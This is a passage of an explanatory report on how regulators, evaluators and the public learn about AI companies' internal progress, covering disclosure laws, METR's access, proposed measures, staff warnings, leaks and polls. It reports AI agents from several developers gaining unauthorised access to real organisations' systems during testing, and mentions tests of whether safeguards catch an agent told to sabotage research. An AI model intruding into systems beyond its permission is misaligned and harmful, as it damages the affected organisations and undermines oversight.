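The second gap is that companies assess a model at particular moments, while an internal model can keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose. The company can also make several versions of the model for different jobs, and each version then changes separately.

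A summary every three months would catch some of these changes, but as progress speeds up, more could change unnoticed between summaries. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year on its capability index, its best score would rise about 7 points between two summaries. At the company's earlier pace, the same rise would have taken almost six months.

The EU's code of practice ties reassessment to events instead of dates. A company must update its assessment when, for example, a model gains access to more tools or computing power. This suits continuous change better, but the company itself decides whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case.

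The third gap is information asymmetry. Customers, researchers and competitors all notice when a company releases a model, but regulators get no such signals about an internal model. A regulator can't demand documents about a model that it doesn't know exists. New York's register will list large developers but not their models. Kwon and Casper also point out that regulators receive summaries, not the underlying test results, so they can't independently check the summaries. In the EU, companies must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities only if they put it on the market.

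The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. This should discourage outright lies in the summaries, but the rule may not apply to misleading statements about the speed of research. The Illinois audit requirement, which became law six months after the paper, addresses the lack of verification more directly, but it applies in only one state and covers only compliance.

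### Who controls access and publication

Most outside scrutiny still depends on agreements between developers and evaluators.

| Form of access | What outsiders see | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model, often for only a few days | The developer | Depends on the agreement |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks (2026) | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact or stop it |
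| METR's assessment of Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic | METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact unpublished material |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Evidence from four developers | Each developer | METR, within what the developers allowed |
| US government partnerships | Whatever the developer shares | The developer, unless the government compels it | Nothing has to become public |
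| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Everything reasonably needed to check compliance | The law | The developer must publish, but may redact |

Testing shows how capable a model is, but little about how the company made it or whether AI sped up the work. The state laws at least don't discourage testing. Under their definitions, giving a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the company doesn't have to publish a release report.

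An evaluator who reads a company's risk report can examine the company's reasoning as well as its model. In May 2026, METR reviewed such a report and found that Anthropic had relied on a survey of only 16 staff. But the evaluator starts from the questions the company chose to answer. METR's November assessment was more useful for measuring acceleration because METR chose its own question and analysed the underlying data.

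Four developers volunteered for the Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risks from their internal AI agents, not the pace of their research. A similar study of pace could help settle whether Anthropic had begun a new acceleration or had caught up with one that OpenAI had already been through, which METR's work on Anthropic left open. Evaluators would need to see comparable internal records from both companies, but a company with something to hide can decline to join a voluntary study.

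Governments can offer developers confidentiality and can sometimes require them to disclose information. The American government's main arrangement with developers is voluntary, but Toner and colleagues suggest that it could use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to require private disclosure if necessary. The proposed federal law would go further and let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). But the law's main sanction is a ban on releasing models that don't comply, which wouldn't deter a company that never planned to release its model.

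An embedded evaluator, whose staff have lasting access inside the company, could follow changes as they happen. Kwon and Casper's closest comparison is nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and see monitoring data in real time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a temporary version of this. Under a permanent arrangement, evaluators could more easily notice, before the next scheduled report, that a new model was speeding up research. The public might still learn nothing, since the company could restrict what the evaluator published. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff might also become less willing to criticise them.

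### What developers could measure

Better access is most useful if evaluators know what to ask for. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and figures about the organisation. One experiment would test how often the company's safeguards catch an AI agent that has been instructed to sabotage research. A simpler proposal is to list what AI agents may do without human approval, such as changing the company's code or launching a training run.

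Two of the measures use figures that companies probably already keep. The first is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = research spending on computing ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on research staff, $500 million on computing for research and $100 million on everything else. Its capital share is 50%. If it triples its spending on computing the next year and keeps its other spending the same, the share rises to 75% ($1.5 billion out of $2 billion).

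A rise in a developer's capital share could mean that AI agents are doing work it would otherwise have hired people to do. It could also mean that the developer paid for a much larger training run, or that computing became more expensive. If the price of computing doubled and the developer bought the same amount, its capital share would rise from 50% to 67% with no change in how it did research.

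The second measure, the distribution of computing power, helps tell these cases apart. The table shows two ways an imaginary company could use its computing power after doubling it in a year.

| Use of computing power (units) | Year 1 | Year 2, ordinary growth | Year 2, more AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 80 | 60 |
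| Running AI agents for the company's own research | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Internal agents compared with customer use | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

In both versions of the second year, the company runs more AI agents than before. With ordinary growth, customer use rises at the same rate, so the ratio in the last row doesn't change. In the other version the ratio more than doubles, which suggests that AI is taking over more of the company's research. This isn't proof, because the ratio would also rise if customers left for a competitor or if the company found a cheaper way to serve them.

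Neither measure shows whether the models are improving faster, but a third, compute efficiency, comes closer. It is the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test. If a company needs half as much as last year, its methods have become twice as efficient. If AI were speeding up the discovery of better methods, the efficiency gains should be large and lasting.

Chan and colleagues consider compute efficiency to be of only low to moderate sensitivity, especially if companies publish a combined figure for the whole industry. Anthropic nevertheless redacted METR's estimates of the company's progress in algorithms. Those estimates may have contained more detail than a single yearly figure, or Anthropic may have judged even a single figure too valuable to share. A combined industry figure would hide much of what outsiders want to know. If one of four equally weighted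 companies doubled its rate of improvement and the others' rates didn't change, the industry average would rise by only 25%.

Most of the 14 measures show automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important step. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, human judgement might still limit the pace. Automating that last task could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the share of work done by AI. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that the companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

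### What the CSET workshop concluded

The workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report took place in July 2025, before any governor had signed one of the three state laws. Participants broadly agreed that runaway acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it now, but disagreed widely about how likely it was. They didn't settle on firm policy recommendations. They generally wanted more transparency, but didn't agree on how much of it should be compulsory or public.

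The report marks two kinds of inside information as both especially valuable and fairly easy to collect: measurements of how fast research is advancing and researchers' own impressions. It also lists the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one as easy to collect. A company could disclose this gap by publishing both models' scores on the same index every three months. If Anthropic had done so in 2026, outsiders could have seen much of the rise in its unreleased models' scores without waiting for METR's report, and the scores wouldn't have revealed how Anthropic trained the models.

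New legal duties could lead developers to share less. Participants with government experience said developers were quite willing to share information informally. If the law specified what to disclose, a company's lawyers might take control of these conversations and allow only what the law required. The required measures could also go out of date. For example, a rule written in 2023 might have required scores on benchmarks that the best models had nearly completed by 2026.

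Toner and colleagues therefore suggest considering softer methods too, such as informal requests and invitations to testify. They also describe a two-tier system in which the government gets sensitive details and the public gets a more general account. But informal sharing works only while companies are willing, and a company has the most reason to stop when its results are alarming.

### Trade secrets, security and rivals

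The state laws let companies redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules didn't apply to METR's assessment because no law had required Anthropic to publish it.

Regulators in other industries can inspect valuable secrets without publishing them. Kwon and Casper mention drug companies, which must submit detailed trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and experts who understand the evidence. A spy or hacker could also steal any extra copy of the evidence. A short summary is safer but harder to check. The Illinois provision for reading documents on company premises is one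 way to let outsiders see the originals without making more copies.

McCandlish's worry that disclosure would help rivals go faster applies mainly to training methods. Competitors learn much less from a test score or a capital share, though either can still reveal that a large improvement is possible. Rivals can see a model's abilities once it is released, so publishing a score before then mainly gives them a head start.

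For these reasons, publishing the pace of progress is easier to defend than publishing what caused it. Anthropic's redactions roughly followed this distinction. Developers could give a regulator more of the evidence about causes in confidential reports, but citizens would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, as they now have to trust METR's. California's regulator is less able to judge than METR was, because developers only have to send it their own summaries.

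## What do warnings from staff, leaks and accidents add?

Outsiders also learn about unreleased models in ways that no law or agreement provides for. In 2026 employees of AI companies issued public warnings, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of its best model, and experimental AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The public learned a lot from these events about what staff believed and what some models could do, but almost nothing about how quickly the models were improving.

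### Open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They presented no new technical evidence. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' abilities and risks but had little obligation to share it, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns outside the company. They asked companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

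All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, had left the company that spring. He refused to promise not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares.

Two years later, staff could sign a warning at much less risk because company leaders supported it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, but those named included Anthropic's chief executive,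 Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces.

The request was also modest. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, in case the world ever needed them. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

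Seventy signatories added comments, mostly about the need for coordination, but a few described what they had seen at work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now he gave Claude high-level instructions and it ran his experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, called the recent pace a shock. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the pace was dangerous yet. These people were well placed to notice a change, but they gave no figures, and an outsider can't tell whether Cloud's experience was typical.

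John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge, which is what a fire alarm does in Yudkowsky's account. Worried engineers could now see that hundreds of colleagues and several executives were worried too. But the list of signatories didn't show whether research had sped up by 30% or by 100%.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

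Jacob Coxon, a researcher and one of the 533 signatories from Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

His main claim was about what his colleagues believed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that more senior employees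 were more concerned.

Outsiders can't easily find out what a company's staff say to one another, so agreement between three named people was valuable. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had given the same warning before. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 10% chance on humanity losing control of AI with catastrophic results. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's is more alarming because the survey question had no ten-year deadline. Still, the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so comparing them can't show whether concern has grown, let alone whether AI progress has accelerated.

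Coxon gave up more than the letter's signatories had. He told Axios in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That is good evidence that he wasn't trying to raise the company's value, though he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected mainly to where the race was heading, which left an investigator little to check.

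### Warnings from senior people

Senior staff know more than most of their colleagues but don't necessarily disclose more. In September, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a paper warning about AI progress. Pachocki and Clark have routine access to their companies' data, which Hinton and Bengio lack, but they also have duties of confidentiality, while Hinton and Bengio can speak freely. Pachocki and Clark's agreement is notable because they work for rival companies, but readers can't tell how much of it rests on unpublished evidence.

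In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence was arriving and that coming models could automate AI research. The news site Common Dreams quoted predictions and appeals from the post, but no test results. The site took the post as an implicit reaction to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, objected that Wang had proposed neither a slowdown at Meta nor government action. Wang had risked little by calling on the whole industry to change without committing Meta to anything.

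### When the law protects an employee

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing staff who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The signatories of the 2024 letter considered ordinary protections inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. California's general law, for example, protects employees who tell the government about a suspected violation of the law, but training a very powerful model very quickly is usually legal.

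California's SB 53 goes further for AI companies. It protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and send them monthly updates on what it is doing in response.

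The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to the press. Suppose an engineer who trains models finds that AI has tripled the pace of the company's research and tells a reporter. The law wouldn't protect the engineer, whose job doesn't include handling safety risks and who went to the press. The subject probably wouldn't qualify either, because the law doesn't define fast research in itself as a catastrophic risk. Coxon's public post would probably have fallen outside the law for similar reasons.

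Evidence about the pace of research is also likely to be a trade secret. Federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation, but this exception doesn't cover giving them to a newspaper.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This gave its staff another form of protection, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who thought the company was deceiving investors about its rate of progress could rely on this law without showing that anyone was in danger. An accurate but uninformative statement, such as "not yet by a factor of 2", would be much harder to call fraud.

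### The Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. According to the draft, quoted in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), the model was larger and more intelligent than the company's Opus models and scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. Within days it had also leaked the source code of its programming tool, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Two leaks so close together suggest carelessness more than a publicity stunt.

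Staff had been using Mythos Preview for 30 days when the first leak occurred. Anthropic announced the model 12 days later, so the leak shortened the public's wait from 42 days to 30.

Outsiders could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had finished training a stronger model and was worried about what hackers might do with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) adds that the drafts described the model as very expensive to run and outlined a slow release, starting with a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity.

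They couldn't work out how much stronger the model was, because none of the quoted passages gives a score. "Dramatically higher" could describe a gain of 4 points on a capability index or of 8, which would be about three or six months of progress at 15 points a year. They also couldn't tell what had produced the gain, or whether another model would soon make a similar one. Anthropic had written the draft to announce a product, so it may have revealed less than an internal memo would have.

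The Decoder also mentioned reports that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that a coming model, code-named Spud, could "really accelerate the economy". Even if the quotation is accurate, outsiders can't know whether he was describing a test result, a forecast or a hope.

### How long incidents stay hidden

AI agents from several developers gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in 2026, during internal training or testing. The table gives the main dates, with the number of days since the incident began in brackets. Anthropic's dates come from its own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and Google's from KTVU. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* give the dates on which OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack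 and recorded the breach of an Australian government website.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public knew of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | By 12 August (55) | 10 September (84) | 23 September (97) |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117) | 30 July (91–120) |
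| Google: three companies | May | No date given | No date given | 18 September (110–140) |

Some figures are ranges because Anthropic and KTVU give only the month. Anthropic's three incidents did not all happen at the same time, so its figures apply to the earliest. Fortune (2026) put the start of the Hugging Face attack at 9 July in an early timeline, but Tom's Hardware dates the attack to the weekend of 11 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted.

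The Medicare portal breach happened early on 19 June Australian time, so the gap was 83 days. The figure of 84 days, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) also gives, mixes time zones.

Much of the delay came before the developers knew about the incidents. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach, then at least another 29 to report it. Anthropic took about three to four months to discover its earliest incident, but only six more days to make all three of its incidents public. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Developers' inside knowledge is less of an advantage when nobody has read the records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything, so they could not have reported the intrusions.

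Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI said it had waited to tell Australia because it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its notice to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard eight days after that. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government may not have welcomed publicity either. Information Age reports that a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to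 agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

By 18 September OpenAI had set itself targets of publicly disclosing incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, these deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August. The public learned of the Medicare breach from Albanese on 23 September.

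An outside review can miss related events if the company sets the review's scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident but to cover only events between 7 and 13 July. They published their 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI had recorded the June breach in Australia at least two weeks earlier, but the breach fell outside the period they were asked to cover.

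Google disclosed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, according to KTVU. Google may already have been preparing to disclose them, but the case still shows why a count of known incidents is only a minimum.

### Capability without a rate

An incident is better evidence of capability than a warning or a draft announcement, because a model has done something and the affected organisation may have its own records. An incident can also reveal a model that outsiders didn't know about. Nolan reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal test model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that public release was no longer "the important barrier for harm".

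However, one success shows only that a model can do something at least once in particular circumstances. To measure a rate of progress, evaluators would have to test older and newer models many times in the same situation. Anthropic's three incidents involved three models, and only the newest stopped after recognising that its target was real. This might reflect better behaviour in newer models, but each model had faced a different task, and Anthropic cautioned that it had not run a controlled comparison.

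Incident counts are an unreliable measure of AI capabilities because they also depend on how much the models are used and how well they are contained. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At a similar rate of one in 20,000, a company that went from 100,000 runs a year to 400,000 should expect 20 incidents a year instead of 5, even if its models hadn't changed. Better containment could make the number fall while the models became more capable.

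Disclosure dates can be even more misleading. The four cases in the table began one a month from April to July. The public learned of all four within ten weeks, starting in mid-July, partly because the first disclosure prompted other companies to search their records. A newspaper reader could easily have mistaken this for a sudden acceleration.

After OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the incidents a "warning shot", a description that could apply whether AI progress was fast or slow.

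## How does the public learn of fast progress, and what does it conclude?

Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast. About as many said so in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and long before METR reported an acceleration. Their concern had risen most in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Polls are therefore weak evidence that the public has noticed a recent change of pace, though they show much about what people do notice.

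### What ChatGPT changed

In 2018 GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, asked Americans to rate 15 global risks, including natural disasters, terrorism and water shortages. Respondents rated harm from AI as the least likely, tied with harm from synthetic biology.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was built on a series of models that OpenAI had finished training early that year. By June, specialists had already been surprised by scores on the MATH benchmark that far exceeded the superforecasters' predictions. To learn anything from that result, most people would have had to hear about it, understand what the test measured and trust whoever reported it. ChatGPT was free and answered in ordinary language, so people could try it on a school essay or a work email and judge the answer for themselves.

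The table combines yearly figures from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), both from the polling organisation Pew Research Center.

| Share of US adults who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard "a lot" about AI | – | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 48% |
| Use or have used ChatGPT | – | – | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
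| Feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Awareness rose steadily for about three years, while concern jumped by 14 points in one year and then stopped rising. The awareness figures start in mid-December 2022, so they can't show how many people first heard of AI in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Pew changed the wording of the first two questions slightly in 2026.

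Few of the newly worried people can have reached their view by using ChatGPT, because only 18% of adults had tried it by July 2023. For use alone to explain a 14-point rise in concern, more than three-quarters of those users would have had to become mostly concerned. Many other people must have relied on the news or on friends. Other AI news that year included OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google that spring to speak about the dangers of AI.

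### Use and work

By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Among people with jobs, 38% used them for tasks at work. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025.

AI use doesn't always grow. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same people in early spring and again in summer 2026, and the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). School holidays may explain part of the drop.

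The AI most people encounter is also quite different from the AI whose progress METR measures. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% of people mentioned chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents. METR thinks Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but only 6% of people used its chatbot, Claude.

People who use free or older models probably have a lower opinion of what AI can do, because those models fail at more long tasks than newer ones do. These polls don't test that. Annenberg asked how often people had used AI in the past month, but not which model they used or whether they paid for it. Its summer results do show how opinions vary with frequency of use.

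| Opinion | Never used AI that month | Used it up to a few times | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be good for the US over ten years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be good for jobs | 7% | 10% | 16% |

Frequent users are much more hopeful overall and somewhat more hopeful about jobs, but they are just as likely as other people to expect harm to jobs. The table can't show that using AI made people more hopeful, because people who already liked the idea of AI may use it more.

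YouGov (2026) asked about ability more directly in a poll for *The Economist* and found that 43% of Americans thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% thought it was about the same and 17% thought it was better. Adults under 45 rated AI more highly than older adults did. Younger adults also use chatbots more, which fits the idea that people who use AI think it more capable, but age groups differ in many other ways.

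Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily make people less worried. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents rated their own knowledge, which people can overestimate. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, polled 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and described Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep."

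### Data centres

For people who never use a chatbot, a new data centre may be the most visible sign of AI's growth. Opposition to building one nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 points, so the change didn't come from questioning different people. Over the same months, the share who thought AI would be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error.

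Many people therefore turned against data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI, perhaps because their main objections could also apply to a factory. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Analysts can learn something from data centres about how much computing power developers will have, but people who live nearby seem to judge them mainly by how they affect the local area.

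### News and politics

People who have no other contact with AI can learn of an expert's alarm from the news. In December 2026 the Irish news site The Journal (2026) asked readers how they felt after Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI. The institute thought AI's capabilities were on track to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham responded with a TikTok video about a "tipping point". Readers of the article would have learned that a government body was worried, but not how fast AI was improving or how anyone had measured it.

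Politics can change people's answers to survey questions about AI without any new information about the technology. Pew asked in 2024 and again in 2026 whether people trusted the government to regulate AI effectively. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose 20 points to 74%. The two groups moved in opposite directions even though they were living with the same AI models.

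### The poll of October 2026

The Associated Press and NORC published the best-known recent poll on 8 October 2026. They surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

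The interviews took place during an unusual month. Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Australia's prime minister had revealed the Medicare breach the day before interviewing began. The result still looks much like earlier ones, including that of an undated poll of registered voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Other or no answer |
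|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% |
| Fox News, registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | About 4% |

The last column accounts for much of the difference between the polls. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% of people chose it. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone picked one of the three views. "About right" was 8 points higher in the AP-NORC poll than in Pew's, "too slow" was 6 points higher and "too fast" was only 1 point higher, which adds up to nearly all of Pew's unsure group. People without a firm view may have chosen one of the milder answers when they had no easy way to say they were unsure. Or opinions may have changed between February and September in ways that happened to produce the same pattern.

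Small changes to a poll question can shift the result as much as months of news. In early May, 71% of people told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. Three weeks later, a similar question produced 65%. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", but that wording practically invites agreement because few people would object to getting it right.

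Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the pace of AI in September than in early summer. YouGov's early-summer poll found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). President Trump had by then spoken against slowing AI down, which may have moved some Republicans. But Democrats were already much more worried than Republicans in March, when Quinnipiac found 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned about AI.

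### Awareness, pace, concern and priority

News stories often treat different poll questions as if they measured one thing called public concern. At least four things are easy to confuse.

| What the question measures | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about AI? | 48% "a lot" (Pew, February 2026) |
| Belief about pace | Is AI moving faster than you expected? | 51% faster, 38% about as expected, 8% not as fast (Quinnipiac, March 2026) |
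| Concern | How concerned are you about AI? | 80% very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac, March 2026) |
| Priority | What is the country's most important problem? | 0.6% named technology (end of 2025) |

The last two rows are compatible, because a person can worry about AI and still worry more about rent. People in the AP-NORC poll rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important, so the figure of eight in ten for human control doesn't show how they rank it against other goals. The question about the country's top problem requires people to choose. That result predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, so the share naming AI may have risen since.

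Quinnipiac's question about pace comes closest to measuring whether people have noticed fast progress, but the answers depend on what people expected. Someone who thought chatbots were a fad could be surprised by slow progress, while a programmer who expected a doubling every four months might not be surprised by a very fast year. In the poll of 1,397 adults, people with and without a degree gave similar answers, but 56% of women were surprised, compared with 45% of men.

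People who say AI is moving too fast are comparing its pace with the pace they would like. They might think AI is improving slowly but that schools and courts are adapting even more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys suggest that this view is common, since members of the public expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon years later than the experts did.

Questions about danger vary just as much. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in August 2023 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. In 2026, only 22% of Americans agreed with YouGov's version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence. The first statement is easier to accept because it only requires thinking that a threat is possible, whereas the second leaves no room for doubt.

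### Experts are more hopeful

People who work on AI are generally more optimistic about it than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of both groups, found this difference along with disagreements about copyright, art and consciousness. In a comparison reported by The Next Web (2026), 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years.

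One explanation is that the public underestimates what AI can do. The survey of practitioners recommends that the public become better informed about AI and that practitioners listen more to people outside the industry. But this explanation fits poorly with the public's forecasts, which put AI progress later than experts do. If people learned that AI was likely to improve sooner than they thought, they might also expect to lose their jobs sooner. Experts have also chosen to work on AI, are often well paid for it and may have more secure jobs than a truck driver, so they can agree with the driver about how capable AI will be and still disagree about whether that is good news.

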